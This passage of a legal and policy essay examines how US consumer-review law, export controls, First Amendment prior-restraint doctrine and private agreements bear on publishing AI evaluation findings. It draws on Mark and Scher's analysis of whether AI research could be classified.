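The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 gives individuals with an ordinary account some extra protection. It voids standard terms that stop customers from publishing reviews or performance assessments of what they have bought, so it would probably protect someone who published a paid chatbot's score on a hacking test. The Act makes exceptions for trade secrets and other confidential information, and it is unlikely to help bounty participants, who are paid for their work.

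### Export rules and published information

American export rules can restrict sharing technical information with foreigners, even inside the United States. The Commerce Department's rules mostly do not apply to unclassified information that has been published. Information counts as published if anyone can obtain it and there are no limits on passing it on. The directive that took Fable 5 offline concerned foreigners' access to two models and did not forbid publishing findings about them.

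This exemption makes full publication legally simpler than controlled access. A researcher who posts an elicitation method on a public website has generally put it beyond the Commerce Department's rules, but a researcher who sends the same method confidentially to a vetted colleague in Brazil may be exporting it. Most technical information needs no licence for most countries, so the burden is often small. But where a licence is needed, the rules discourage controlled access, even though it is the more cautious option, as the organisers of the 2012 meeting on bird flu discovered.

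Research that scientists intend to publish is also largely exempt from export rules, but only if they are free to publish it. The exemption still applies if a sponsor checks a paper for its own proprietary information or delays it briefly to protect a patent. But a university team that must get approval for every text, as under OpenAI's publication clause, could lose the exemption. The team would then have to consider export rules before discussing unpublished results with its own foreign students.

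Separate rules for military technology are stricter, and they once covered encryption. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as an academic project. The government said he needed a licence. In 1996 a federal district court agreed with him that source code was a form of speech. An appeals court later ruled in his favour but withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide. *Bernstein* is therefore encouraging for researchers, but it is not a binding precedent.

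### The argument about classifying AI research

Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, consider whether Congress could classify privately conducted AI research, as it did with nuclear research. They argue that the First Amendment protects academic research and probably commercial research too, and that a ban on publishing it would be a classic prior restraint. The government would then have to convince a court that the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Their legal warning is more credible because they are sympathetic to the idea of classification.

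They also give a historical reason for such secrecy. Before the United States had an atomic bomb programme with classification rules, physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld some of their results, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got a similar measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The example supports withholding a decisive result, but the physicists did so voluntarily, without needing a law.

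The legal argument against a general ban on publishing AI research is convincing. A paper on a better training method might contribute to a disaster only years later, after many other people had built on it, and such a distant harm is hard to call immediate. But the immediacy test might not protect every part of a paper equally. A court could suppress the attack code in an appendix even if it would never suppress a warning about a model. A narrow law about working details would therefore have a better chance of surviving in court than the broad scheme Mark and Scher examine.

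The test is also less settled than Mark and Scher's summary suggests. Stewart's phrase comes from a separate opinion that only one other justice joined, and the judge in the *Progressive* case applied it loosely. They acknowledge that few courts have ruled on classifying research, and that commercial research may receive less protection than academic work. In a real emergency, judges might accommodate the government much more than the case law implies.

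The government may not need to test this in court, because it can get most of the secrecy it wants by agreement. A few companies do much of the frontier research, and they need government contracts, clearances and goodwill. The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 already offers developers confidentiality and nondisclosure. Companies can then pass similar terms on to their testers, who have much less bargaining power. These agreements would not bind an independent academic who had signed nothing, but that academic is also unlikely to have seen an unreleased model.

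Enforcement would be difficult even if a classification law survived. Prosecuting someone for revealing a secret can require the government to confirm the secret or disclose more of it at trial, and Mark and Scher report that officials often prefer to deal with leaks administratively. Administrative penalties work against an employee who can lose a clearance or a job, but they give the government little power over a foreign researcher or an amateur like Morland who works from public sources.
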